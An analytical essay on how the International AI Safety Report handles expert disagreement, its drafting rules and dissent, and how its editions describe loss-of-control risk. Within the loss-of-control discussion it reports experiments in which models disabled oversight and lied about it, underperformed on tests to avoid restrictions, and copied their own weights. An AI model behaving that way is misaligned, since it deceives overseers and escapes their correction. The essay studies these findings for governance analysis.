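# Reporting expert disagreement instead of consensus in international AI risk reports

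## What a scientific assessment is and how it can report disagreement

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring assessment written for governments. It covers what advanced artificial intelligence can do, what risks it carries and how to manage them. It began at the November 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, where 29 countries and the European Union agreed to support it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. His team published an interim version in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

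In the newest edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that expert opinion on how likely AI is to escape human control "varies greatly". Some experts consider such an escape implausible, and others think it likely enough to deserve attention, given how bad it could be. This is reported disagreement, meaning a passage that describes the experts' positions without choosing between them. A minister who reads it learns what experts think but still has to decide whom to believe. The authors could instead have argued until they had a sentence that all of them would sign, which is roughly how the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research. That would have produced an agreed finding, which is a statement about the world that the authors assert jointly.

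The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as a chatbot that also writes software, but not a program that only plays chess. Loss of control is a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. These scenarios vary in severity, and some experts give credence to outcomes as extreme as human extinction. Experts also disagree about timelines, the estimates of when AI will reach stated levels of capability, and the urgency of these risks depends on them. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, recorded that some experts thought risks such as AI-enabled attacks and loss of control were decades away, while others thought general-purpose AI could cause harm on the scale of whole societies within a few years.

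### Assessments, reviews, surveys and petitions

In a scientific assessment, appointed experts judge what existing research shows and report it to policymakers. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) traces international assessments to 1955, when the UN General Assembly set up a committee on the effects of atomic radiation. The committee evaluated the science but had no power to regulate; other bodies, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, used its findings to write standards. Velasco and colleagues credit this separation with keeping the committee's work trusted through decades of geopolitical tension. Later bodies copied this arrangement on a larger scale. According to Geden (2025), the IPCC's sixth assessment involved more than 700 selected authors and drew on tens of thousands of articles. The AI report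 is smaller, with a little over 100 experts, including an Expert Advisory Panel that advises the chair and is nominated by about 30 countries and several international bodies.

A literature review covers much of the same material as a scientific assessment, but its authors usually appoint themselves and write for colleagues, who can go back to the original papers. A minister can't realistically do that, so assessors have to judge how far the papers deserve trust as well as summarise them.

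A survey collects and counts opinions. Respondents do not have to read anything first or defend their answers to those who disagree.

People sign a petition to endorse a text that someone else has written. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, quoted one in which hundreds of AI experts declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority". He gave the speech a week before he hosted the Bletchley summit as British prime minister. The signatures show that many experts hold this view, but not how many read the text and declined to sign. The text is also a demand, and an assessment on the model of the radiation committee leaves demands to others.

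When an assessment reports disagreement, it becomes somewhat like a survey, because it is describing what experts believe. A survey, however, would also include the number of experts who hold each view.

### Four forms of an answer

Suppose the minister's question is whether AI systems will escape human control before 2040. The sample answers below are invented.

An agreed finding might read, "AI systems will not escape human control before 2040." This commits the authors to a claim that events can prove wrong. During drafting, an author who doubts the sentence has to give way, leave, or get the wording softened. The softening can continue until the text reads "AI systems could escape human control", which few people would dispute and which tells a minister very little.

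Authors can also attach a rating, as in "AI systems are unlikely to escape human control before 2040 (low confidence)." The IPCC has one scale for likelihood, which is how probable an outcome is, and another for confidence, which is how well supported the finding is. The invented sentence uses both, so the minister learns that the authors lean towards "no" on poor evidence. Ratings help authors who share a doubt much more than authors who disagree with each other, since someone who expects an escape cannot sign "unlikely" at any level of confidence.

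A report could describe the positions this way, "Some experts consider an escape before 2040 implausible, while others consider it likely." Everybody can sign this sentence because it is true whichever camp is right, and it would still be true if AI systems escaped in 2035. It also fits both an evenly split field and one with 95 experts on one side and five on the other. In the lopsided case it creates false balance, which means presenting positions as equally supported when they are not. A good description partly makes up for the missing information by giving the reasons for the disagreement. Bengio and colleagues trace the dispute over loss of control to different expectations about what future AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and where people will deploy it. A minister can then at least ask which of those expectations is proving correct.

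Finally, the authors can print a distribution of numerical estimates: "Of 50 experts who gave a probability for an escape before 2040, 30 put it below 5%, 12 between 5% and 50%, and eight above 50%." This shows the minister how many experts hold each view, but not why they disagree. The result also depends on who is asked. Bengio and colleagues cite a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, and "superforecasters", generalists with a strong forecasting record, gave 8%. To choose between these medians, someone has to decide which group counts as the experts.

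One assessment can use several of these forms, sometimes on the same question. In the 2025 edition, Bengio reported a "broad consensus" that AI at the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control, and described three positions on the following years. A year later, Bengio and colleagues dropped the reference to consensus from their summary and wrote that current systems lack the capabilities, which is a claim about AI rather than about what researchers believe.

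### Uncertainty, disagreement and ignorance

Disagreement is different from uncertainty and ignorance, though people use "experts disagree" and "nobody knows" interchangeably. Disagreement means that people are confident of different things, uncertainty means that everyone is unsure, and ignorance means that nobody has studied the matter. Each of the three invented panels below has five experts, who each give the probability that AI systems will escape human control before 2040.

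| Pattern | Five estimates (%) | Average (%) | What lies behind them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 35, 38, 40, 42, 45 | 40 | All five have read the same studies, and the studies are inconclusive |
| Disagreement | 2, 2, 2, 97, 97 | 40 | Three are nearly sure it will not happen, two are nearly sure it will |
| Ignorance | 10, 25, 40, 50, 75 | 40 | There are no studies, and all five are guessing |

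An assessment that reported only the average would give the minister the same answer, 40%, for all three panels, even though no expert on the divided panel gave that estimate. Reporting the median (the middle estimate) instead would be worse for the divided panel, because its median of 2% doesn't reflect the view of the two experts who expect an escape. The median for each of the other two panels is still 40%.

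Printing all five numbers shows that the experts disagree, but it does not reliably show when they lack evidence. People with no evidence often choose the same round number, and five guesses of 40% would look like strong agreement. The only way to tell guesses from informed estimates is to ask what the experts based them on, so a report should describe that basis alongside the distribution.

The 2026 edition contains examples of each pattern. Studies suggest that AI developers learn to do three times as much with the same computing power each year, but this estimate is uncertain because data are limited, and the gain could be anywhere from twofold to sixfold. Economists disagree about jobs. Some expect new work to offset the losses, while others argue that widespread automation could cut employment and wages significantly. Much of this disagreement comes from different assumptions about whether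 AI will eventually do nearly all economically valuable tasks more cheaply than people. Bengio and colleagues find "minimal empirical understanding" of what happens when AI systems speed up AI research itself, and they list the question among their "evidence gaps", the passages on what researchers have yet to establish.

The patterns also overlap. Experts disagree about automated AI research too, and the lack of data probably contributes, because people can stay confident in different views for a long time when there is little evidence to contradict them.

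### The evidence dilemma

It may not be obvious why a minister should care about the pattern. Suppose an escape would cost 100 billion pounds and a precaution costing 20 billion would fully prevent it. If the probability of an escape is 40%, the expected loss is 40 billion, so the precaution is worth buying whichever panel the 40% came from.

The cases differ in what the minister would gain by waiting for more research. Suppose each of the five experts on the divided panel is equally likely to be right, and a year of research would reveal which camp is mistaken. There is then a 40% chance that the minister ends up paying the 20 billion, and a 60% chance that she can skip the precaution and live with a 2% risk, an expected loss of 2 billion. Her expected cost is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 2 = 9.2 billion, less than half the cost of acting at once, provided that nothing goes wrong during the year. With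 the panel that is merely uncertain, another year of similar studies would probably leave the estimate near 40%, so she would pay the 20 billion anyway, after a year of unnecessary risk. Where nobody has studied the matter, she cannot work out the value of waiting beforehand, because nobody knows how far the first decent study would move the estimates.

The minister with the divided panel should look for the crux, a question whose answer would change one side's mind, and should worry about how long the answer will take. That delay is central to what the report calls the evidence dilemma. Bengio wrote in 2025 that measures governments take early, on limited evidence, may prove ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared. If capabilities jump suddenly, it may become impossible to reduce the risk. He named two kinds of framework that might ease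 the dilemma. One triggers specific measures when new evidence of a risk appears. The other requires developers to supply evidence of safety before they release a model, which shifts the burden of missing evidence from the public to the company.

The dilemma also affects how authors report their findings. If they print only what experts agree on, they may have nothing to print until the experts agree, and by then the minister may already have had to decide. Reporting disagreement lets them publish in time but leaves the minister with a harder problem.

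The dilemma has also shaped the report's contents. Bengio and colleagues limited the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", those at the frontier of what AI can do, because they consider the dilemma most acute where scientific understanding is weakest. They say the evidence on AI-generated media and on cybersecurity is now robust, whereas the evidence on risks that depend on future capabilities consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Authors who choose their subjects this way will often write "experts disagree", so the frequency of that phrase is a poor measure of how divided AI researchers are in general.

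### Bletchley and the IPCC model

The comparison with climate science predates the summit. On 19 October 2023, Suleyman published an opinion piece titled *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023). *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) followed eight days later and sets out design principles for such a body. Its co-authors include Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google.

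In his speech between those two dates, Sunak called for a global expert panel inspired by the IPCC, which, he said, "was set up to reach an international scientific consensus". A few minutes earlier, he had described losing control of AI as an unlikely but extreme case and noted that experts disagreed about it, saying that "some experts think it will never happen at all".

In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) announced that every country present had agreed to nominate experts and that Bengio would chair the first report. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) sets out the terms. The authors were to summarise the best existing research instead of producing new material, identify priorities for further research, make no policy recommendations and publish before the next summit. The stated aim was a "shared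 science-based understanding" of the risks. The text does not contain the word "consensus" or require the authors to agree.

The IPCC is an appealing model for anyone who wants governments to take AI risk seriously. Velasco and colleagues note that its assessments formed the scientific foundation of the Paris Agreement on climate change, and 195 governments have a stake in the result because they approve its summaries line by line. But the IPCC's sixth assessment cycle took eight years, and Bengio's team had about six months to produce its interim version. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, pointed to further tensions. Involving more stakeholders wins political support but slows the work, and insisting on peer-reviewed research excludes the most current information, which AI companies hold privately. Carnegie's analysts concluded that no single body could meet all these needs and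 suggested that the United Nations run its own process, with governments deeply involved. UN News' *‘The science is here’* (2026) reported that a UN panel published its first assessment of AI in July 2026.

In the foreword to the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) wrote that he and his co-authors had tried to treat disagreement among experts "with intellectual honesty". He hoped that examining these differences would inform policy and prompt research that might resolve them. The report's summary described work on general-purpose AI as "not yet settled science", and the 75 contributors stated there that they still disagreed on several questions, minor and major.

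## The rules of the International AI Safety Report and the dissent they recorded

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety: principles and procedures* (2024) set out the rules for the work on 1 February 2024, more than three months before the report was first published. Under paragraph 8, reports should state clearly where experts agree. Where experts disagree, the authors should describe the dispute objectively and explain "where and why" it exists.

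The word "why" matters because a minister who knows the reasons for a disagreement can look for its crux. But the paragraph does not require numbers, and the rules neither define an expert nor specify how many must agree before there is a consensus. Authors can therefore comply without telling a minister whether the field is evenly split or mostly on one side.

The rules also allow authors to say which side of a scientific dispute has better evidence, so those who only describe the positions do so by choice. Paragraph 6 says they should evaluate the evidence "with objectivity and impartiality", and that evaluation may favour one side. Bengio accepted this in a note at the end of the interim version, saying he expected the next edition to be more explicit, in some cases, about how compelling particular studies were. Paragraph 11 forbids policy recommendations, but a judgement about scientific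 evidence is not a policy recommendation.

The commissioning terms of November 2023 did not mention consensus, but by February it was an official aim. The UK government's press release *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, published the same day as the rules, said the Expert Advisory Panel would work "to build a broad consensus" on AI safety research. It also credited bodies such as the IPCC with inspiring the principles, although the rules contain nothing like the line-by-line approval that governments give to IPCC summaries.

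### Who decides the wording

Under paragraph 17, the chair has the final decision on the report's scope, writers and content, "including wording in the final version". He also appoints the senior advisers. The panel meets at least twice while each report is being developed, comments on drafts and advises him. A secretariat hosted by the UK government collates the panel's comments and coordinates the resulting edits.

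Paragraphs 31 to 33 cover disputes on the panel. Suppose a draft includes a sentence that some experts consider loss of control likely within a decade, and one member finds it alarmist. The chair and the secretariat first seek consensus among the panel. If the panel's meetings do not produce one, the chair decides. Members then receive a near-final version, and anyone who still objects can have a differing view noted in a footnote or an appendix. The objector cannot change the sentence or delay publication, and the rules do not require the chair to reply.

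This power is small, but nobody else outside the chair's office has as much. Writers and senior advisers take "shared credit" for the report under paragraph 20, but no paragraph entitles them or outside reviewers to record a dissent. Bengio excluded input from companies for the interim version to avoid conflicts of interest, then invited it for the 2025 edition, whose reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. If one of these companies objected to a passage and the writers disagreed, readers would have no way of knowing.

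In 2024 and 2025 the report stated that the experts writing it "collectively had full discretion over its content". Paragraph 17 let the chair overrule any of them, so the statement is hard to reconcile with the rules unless it means that nobody outside the group could overrule the group. In both years the report also carried a disclaimer that it "does not represent the views of the Chair", which is odd because he had the final say on every sentence. Bengio and colleagues softened this to "does not necessarily represent" in 2026. The disclaimer is less strange where the report describes disagreement, because a chair can approve an accurate description of a view that he thinks is wrong.

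### Disagreement in the field and disagreement on the panel

The rules treat disagreement differently depending on who disagrees. The report describes disputes among researchers generally in its main text, as part of the findings, but puts a panel member's objection to that text in a footnote or an appendix, where a busy minister is unlikely to see it.

The same opinion can end up in the report's main text or in an appendix. A panel member who considers loss of control implausible might object to a draft that mentions only experts who fear it. The chair can meet the objection by adding that other experts consider it implausible, which leaves no dissent to put in an appendix. If the draft instead stated, as an agreed finding, that loss of control was likely, he would have to change the claim, weaken it or leave the member dissatisfied.

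A report that describes disagreement should therefore attract few dissenting notes about the science. Any notes should be about problems that adding a view held by "some experts" would not fix, such as the tone or the choice of subjects. The notes in the 2024 interim version fit this expectation, though there are only two of them.

Both dissents appear in an appendix headed "Differing views" and come from Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, a public research funder. In one, he objected that the general tone was "excessively negative". He accepted that the text described the future of AI as not predetermined, but he worried that readers could come away thinking the outlook for humanity was bleak whatever anybody did, and that this could undermine the report's effect on policymakers.

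In the other note, he asked for future editions to include an assessment of how generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) affects education, democratic processes and the way people get information. He also wanted them to cover regulatory approaches alongside technical solutions. He called it a "significant omission" that the report did not discuss human rights assessments, which developers could carry out before they build or deploy a system.

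Seoighe did not claim in either note that the authors had misread a study or overstated a probability. His warning about tone is a prediction about readers, and he offers no evidence for it in his few lines in the appendix. The prediction is still plausible, because a minister who believes that nothing will help has little reason to act. Paragraph 11 limits how far the report can meet his request for regulatory approaches, since authors who must stay neutral on policy can list approaches but cannot say much about which to adopt.

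The other 31 panel members did not necessarily agree with the text. The 75 contributors, who included the panel, stated in the same document that they disagreed with one another on major questions. The appendix shows only who was willing to object in print, which may have been risky for some members. The US nominee worked at the Department of Commerce and the UK nominee was the government's chief scientific adviser, so other governments could have read a dissenting note from either as official policy.

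In the key findings of the 2025 edition, Bengio warned that uncertainty about AI "can evoke fatalism", then reminded readers that the decisions of societies and governments will determine which path they take. Reading this as a kind of answer to the complaint about tone is a guess, because he does not mention Seoighe there.

Seoighe's request for wider coverage was less successful. The 2025 contents page has a heading for the manipulation of public opinion but none for education, democracy or human rights. A year later, Bengio and colleagues deliberately narrowed the scope, saying they wanted to complement other assessments that deal with broader concerns, including human rights.

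### What became of the right to dissent

The contents pages of the 2025 and 2026 editions list no appendix of differing views. The opening pages of both editions, including the 2025 key findings and the 2026 executive summary, contain no note in a panel member's name, and the footnotes there deal with scope, definitions and late developments. These later editions have no single place where a reader could look for dissent, though paragraph 33 would also allow a dissenting footnote deep in a chapter, which a contents page would not show.

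Panel members still had the right to have their dissent noted in the 2025 edition. The UK government's web page for that edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), states that the team developed the report in line with the principles and procedures. The panel members either had no remaining objections or preferred not to publish them.

The rules for the 2026 report are less clear. Paragraph 15 limits everything after it to the first two publications, the interim version and the 2025 edition. That includes the chair's final say and the right to a noted dissent. The principles, including paragraph 8, come before paragraph 15, so its limit does not cover them. Under paragraph 14, the rules should be reviewed and updated before any further report.

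The UK government's page for the rules shows no such update. As of October 2025, its log recorded only one change since publication, a new list of panel members in July 2025. The report has since moved to its own website, where any revised rules would presumably appear. Under the February 2024 text, the instruction to describe disagreement covers the 2026 edition, but the procedure for dissent does not.

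Official descriptions of the panel have changed more than the rules have. The UK government wrote on its page for the interim version that the panel had overseen the work, a larger role than the rules give it. According to the "Differing views" appendix, the chair and secretariat "worked to reach consensus" among the panel's members. Bengio (2025), *Second Key Update*, a shorter publication released between editions in November 2025, states that the panel "provided technical feedback only".

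Bengio and colleagues repeated that phrase in 2026. They write that the panel, the senior advisers, and representatives of industry and civil society review a consolidated draft. The writers and the chair then incorporate the feedback "where appropriate". Bengio and colleagues do not mention seeking a consensus on the panel. Panel members who have only given technical feedback have less need of a dissenting note, because nobody is claiming that they agreed.

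### The stated reasons and the hope of consensus

Bengio describes disagreement mainly because there is often no agreement to report. He called research on general-purpose AI "not yet settled science" and wrote in 2024 that a scientific consensus on the risks was "still being forged", so in many cases the interim version did not offer confident views. He hoped that pointing out gaps in the literature would encourage research to fill them. Policymakers would have to judge for themselves how cautious to be about ambiguous risks.

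In 2025, Bengio qualified the first of these phrases, writing that the research was "in many cases" not yet settled science. The qualification was needed because the same edition describes several harms, including scams and biased outputs, as well established.

The field is unsettled, which is a good reason not to pretend that experts agree. But even without a consensus, the authors could attach confidence ratings to tentative findings or count how many experts hold each view. The lack of agreement therefore doesn't explain why they so often describe positions in words alone.

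The interim version of the International AI Safety Report also presented disagreement as something its contributors hoped to reduce. They wanted to move "closer towards consensus". In the conclusion, they argued that AI's effects could be profound and its progress rapid, so the precautionary principle implied "an urgent need to broker consensus".

Research can end a disagreement by showing that one side is wrong, as Bengio hoped in his foreword. Brokering a consensus instead means finding wording that both sides will accept, and that wording may give governments less information than an honest account of the dispute would.

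| Edition | Contributors' own disagreement | Stated hope | Panel dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 (interim) | They "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major" | "moving closer towards consensus" | Appendix with two notes |
| January 2025 | The same words | "greater consensus" in the international community | No appendix in the contents |
| February 2026 | "contributors differ on some points" | "a shared understanding" | No appendix in the contents |

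A shared understanding was the official objective from the start, so the 2026 wording is not a new goal. But the hope that consensus will follow no longer appears in the foreword and introduction. Shared understanding need not lead to consensus, since rival camps can understand why they disagree and still disagree for decades.

The contributors' description of their own disagreement also changed. In the earlier editions, they wrote as "we" and called some of the disputed questions major. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues mentioned the disagreement in half a sentence, then stated the contributors' shared belief that the world needs constructive and transparent scientific discussion of AI.

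None of the three statements identifies which questions divide the contributors or how many people are on each side. That seems a missed opportunity. Many of the contributors had reviewed drafts and knew the evidence, so a poll of them would have been better informed than most surveys of AI researchers, and it would have cost little. It would have shown ministers how far the people behind the report disagreed, though it would not have measured opinion in the whole field, because the chair chooses the writers and governments nominate the panel.

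### Governments that approve no text

No government approves any edition, although official statements have sometimes suggested that governments are more closely involved. In the February 2024 UK government press release, Bengio said that the countries behind the Bletchley Declaration would "all have a hand in its writing". The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report (2025) described the report as "backed by over 30 countries and international organisations" in a press release, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*. According to the UK government's list of panel members, the panel will promote the findings in members' own countries.

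Every edition has a disclaimer that separates the report from the views of the governments that supported it. On its page for the 2025 edition, the UK government also stated that neither governments nor industry had influenced the content.

A minister who dislikes a finding can therefore correctly reply that her government never agreed to it and that its nominee only gave technical feedback. Her government can also leave the panel without retracting anything; the United States, for example, is missing from the 2026 panel. She would find it much harder to disown a finding that her own officials had approved.

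The main argument for giving governments a bigger role is that deep involvement by member states can give scientific conclusions political legitimacy and make policymakers more willing to act on them. Carnegie Endowment analysts, who made this argument, wanted such involvement in the broad UN process they proposed, and recommended that a separate body continue annual assessments of the risks of advanced AI.

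The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggests a compromise. An advisory council could add dissenting footnotes to the annual report, much as Bengio's panel could, but it could also amend the text by a two-thirds vote. The council would then approve the whole report, by consensus if possible and by two-thirds if not. In a council of 30, an amendment would need 20 votes, so 11 members could block it. Members who lost the vote could still add footnotes.

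The full version, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), also recommended that working groups publish their own reports as preliminary drafts. Readers could then compare these drafts with what the council approved.

Bengio's rules make that comparison unnecessary because governments cannot take anything out, which gives them and everyone else a reason to trust the text. A government also cannot easily claim that a finding surprised it, since its own nominee saw the draft. But governments have less reason to feel bound by a report they did not approve than by one they approved line by line.

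How much this matters depends on the sentence. A government that approved an agreed finding that AI systems were likely to escape human control would concede something others could quote back at it. If the sentence said instead that some experts expect an escape and others consider it implausible, the government would concede only that experts disagree, and could keep its existing policy.

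## How the report describes disagreement about loss of control

In the January 2025 edition, Bengio called the probability of loss of control "particularly contested" compared with that of other AI risks. Each edition covers loss of control in a few lines of the executive summary and several pages of a later chapter. Most ministers will read only the summary, so its content matters.

### Three versions of the passage

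| | May 2024 (interim) | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of loss of control | Society can no longer meaningfully constrain AI systems, even if they are clearly causing harm | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it | As in 2025, but the chapter adds that regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible" |
| Current systems, in the summary | "Broad consensus" that they lack the capabilities | "Broad consensus" that they lack the capabilities | They lack the capabilities but are improving in relevant areas |
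| Expert opinion, in the summary | Experts disagree about how plausible the scenarios are, when they might occur and how hard they would be to mitigate | Some experts say implausible, some say likely, some say modest likelihood but severe enough to deserve attention | No mention |
| Expert opinion, in the chapter | Implausible, likely, or low likelihood but severe | Implausible, likely, or modest likelihood but severe | Implausible, or likely enough to deserve attention given the severity |

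In the second version, Bengio moved the three camps from the chapter to the summary and reworded the middle position. In 2024 these experts saw loss of control as a "low-likelihood" risk, and eight months later as a "modest-likelihood" one. He gave no reason for the change. He did report new evidence about AI systems. An outside organisation had tested o1, then OpenAI's newest system, and found the basic capabilities for simple scheming, which means pursuing goals by evading human oversight. Bengio called the overall advance modest. Results like these could lead experts to raise their estimates, but he cited no survey showing that any had.

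In 2026, Bengio and colleagues removed all mention of experts from the summary. They write there that AI systems have become better at telling tests from real use and at finding loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. They describe the disagreement among experts about the risk only in the chapter, so a minister who reads just the summary would not learn of it.

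The chapter describes one group of experts who find loss of control scenarios implausible and another who find them "sufficiently likely" to merit attention, given how severe they could be. It no longer gives a separate position to experts who consider loss of control likely, so an expert who puts the probability at 70% and one who puts it at 3% could both belong to the second group.

The experiments in the same chapter give no reason for dropping the most worried camp. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", the models sometimes disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it. Some models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. In at least one laboratory study, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained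 model) to new servers. Bengio and colleagues also note that models usually failed in basic ways or got caught, and that agents still lost track of longer tasks. None of this evidence concerns what experts believe. The chapter does not report that anyone who once thought loss of control likely has changed their mind, so merging the two camps looks like an editorial decision.

After describing the two positions, Bengio and colleagues conclude that loss of control can be understood as a risk with "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity". This wording presents disagreement among experts as uncertainty. A minister who cannot tell which experts to believe may reasonably be uncertain herself, but if she thinks the experts are all unsure, she has no reason to look for the crux of their disagreement.

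### A close reading of the 2025 summary

The 2025 summary combines an agreed finding with a reported disagreement. The agreed finding is that current AI lacks the capabilities for loss of control. In the chapter, Bengio wrote more firmly that existing systems "are not capable of undermining human control". "Existing" meant as of 5 December 2024, when the writing ended. The agreed finding had started to become outdated before publication. OpenAI announced strong test results for a new model, o3, and Bengio added a note saying that these results were relevant to loss of control, among other risks. He asked readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the risk assessments were written.

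The report's description of the disagreement is harder to use because it attributes each view to "some" experts. That description would be true whether 90% of them considered loss of control implausible or 90% considered it likely.

The summary doesn't name any experts, although several well-known researchers have made their estimates public. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who gives a 99% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI, with Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists two of the report's own contributors, Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano, at about 50%. Hinton was a senior adviser to the 2025 and 2026 editions, and Christiano advised on the interim version before he joined the US AI Safety Institute. The report couldn't use these estimates unchanged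 in a passage on loss of control, because AI could also cause a catastrophe while people still control it, for example if terrorists used it to make a weapon.

The words for probability are also vague. Suppose two experts both put the chance of loss of control at 2%. One calls that implausible, and the other calls it a modest likelihood that warrants attention. They agree about the science but disagree about whether a 2% chance of disaster deserves a government's time, which is a question for the minister. The summary would still present them as disagreeing about likelihood.

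The chapter describes three camps of experts according to how likely they think loss of control is "within the next several years", but the box of key points at the start of the chapter describes the same camps without any period. An expert who is sure that AI will escape human control in the 2060s would belong to the "implausible" camp under the first description and the "likely" camp under the second.

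The chapter contains a much more useful finding on timing, which the summary's passage on loss of control leaves out. Bengio wrote that if AI progress is extremely rapid, it is impossible to rule out that in the next several years AI will develop the capabilities needed for what he calls active loss of control, where AI systems themselves undermine human control. If progress is slower, he wrote, AI is unlikely to develop them in that time. He distinguishes this from passive loss of control, where people hand over decisions and stop checking them.

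Some arithmetic shows how much this finding narrows the dispute. Let r be an expert's probability that progress will be extremely rapid, and let u be her probability that AI will develop the capabilities even if progress is slower. AI can't actively undermine control without the capabilities, so her probability of loss of control can be at most

r + (1 − r) × u.

If "unlikely" means a 10% chance of loss of control without extremely rapid progress, someone who considers loss of control more likely than not must put the chance of such progress, r, above 44%, because r + 0.1 × (1 − r) has to exceed 0.5. She needs a still higher r unless she believes that any AI able to escape would do so. An expert who accepts Bengio's finding and gives extremely rapid progress a 20% chance can put the chance of loss of control no higher than 28%. Much of the disagreement about loss of control over the next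 several years is therefore disagreement about the pace of progress.

### How well the chapters explain the dispute

The report's rules call for explaining "where and why" experts disagree. The chapters do this better than the summaries, but they explain why experts disagree much better than they explain where.

In the interim version, Bengio said the dispute was over whether developers would build sufficiently capable AI agents in the medium term and whether researchers and governments would find ways to control them in time. He said it was hard to resolve because researchers had no agreed method for assessing the likelihood of loss of control. He added that expert opinion could offer some guidance but not replace research. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly notes that there is still no standard way to calculate a probability for existential risk.

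The 2025 chapter discusses in more detail the evidence on whether future AI systems will be able to undermine human control and whether they would do so. On the second question, Bengio discussed misalignment, an AI system's tendency to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with what people intend. In one study, people with limited time rated an AI system's summaries. The system learned to make them more convincing but less true, and some included invented quotations that the raters believed. But training on human feedback has also made AI systems much less likely to produce offensive text, and AI can help people give better feedback. Bengio concluded that the evidence was mixed on whether these problems would become easier or harder to fix as AI improves.

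Bengio also set out a mathematical argument that worries some researchers. Most goals are harder to achieve if an overseer can interfere, so a capable system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to evade oversight. Even a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. He then explained the argument's main weakness. Some of the key mathematical models assume that every possible way for a system to generalise from its training is equally likely, but developers have considerable influence over the goals their systems end up with, as he had pointed out in 2024.

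Bengio and colleagues left this argument out of the 2026 chapter and relied more on experiments. The chapter is easier to follow as a result, but a minister who hears the argument from a worried researcher will no longer find the objection to it there.

The 2026 chapter gives two reasons why some experts consider catastrophic outcomes implausible. Some argue that AI will never develop the necessary capabilities, and some argue that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour before it causes a catastrophe. A government can ignore the problem if the first argument is right, but if safety depends on monitoring, somebody has to build it and pay for it. Bengio and colleagues do not say how many sceptics rely on each argument, so a minister reassured by the sceptics might cut funding for the monitoring that some of them are counting on.

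No chapter identifies an observation that would change either side's mind. Bengio and colleagues list evidence gaps, such as the need for better models of how threats could develop, but filling these gaps would not necessarily change anyone's view.

### Studies of why experts disagree

Outside the report, researchers have tried to find these cruxes by bringing the two sides together. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 with 80 experts on various risks and 89 superforecasters. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams, and finally saw other teams' arguments. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

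The AI experts gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI killed at least 10% of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and about 2%. Few participants changed their minds after months of discussion. They had volunteered for a long exercise on existential risk, so their medians are a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe. Their continued disagreement is more informative, because they had the time and a financial reason to listen to each other.

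To find out why they hadn't moved, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller study in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed about the danger. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published in 2024, describes the study. The concerned group, all experts in the field, gave a median probability of 20% that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics were mostly superforecasters, and their median was 0.12%. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents design the research together. The participants looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates as much as possible.

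One of the best questions for narrowing the disagreement was whether an independent evaluator would conclude before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point.

Despite the gap between these numbers, both groups expected that AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. Their answers were also close when the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do humanity severe harm, such as a major fall in population or very low wellbeing, and the concerned group gave 40%. 80,000 Hours made this result the headline finding of *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024). When asked when AI would replace humans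 as the main force deciding what happens in the future, the concerned group gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450.

That question is probably closer to loss of control than any question about extinction. A minister would learn more from the two medians than from the words "implausible" and "likely", because the medians show that both groups expected humans to lose their leading role eventually but disagreed by about four centuries on when. The sceptics thought society would have a long time to adapt, while the concerned group thought it might have a couple of decades. A minister could use this to ask, for example, what governments would need to have in place by 2045.

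*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), which presented the collaboration in the journal *Risk Analysis*, has the subtitle "Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration". These limits might exist because the sceptics did not know the arguments for concern, expected different things to happen in the next few years, or had a fundamentally different view of how the world works. The first explanation is unlikely because the sceptics spent weeks reading and debating those arguments, and the small effect of the best short-term cruxes counts against the second.

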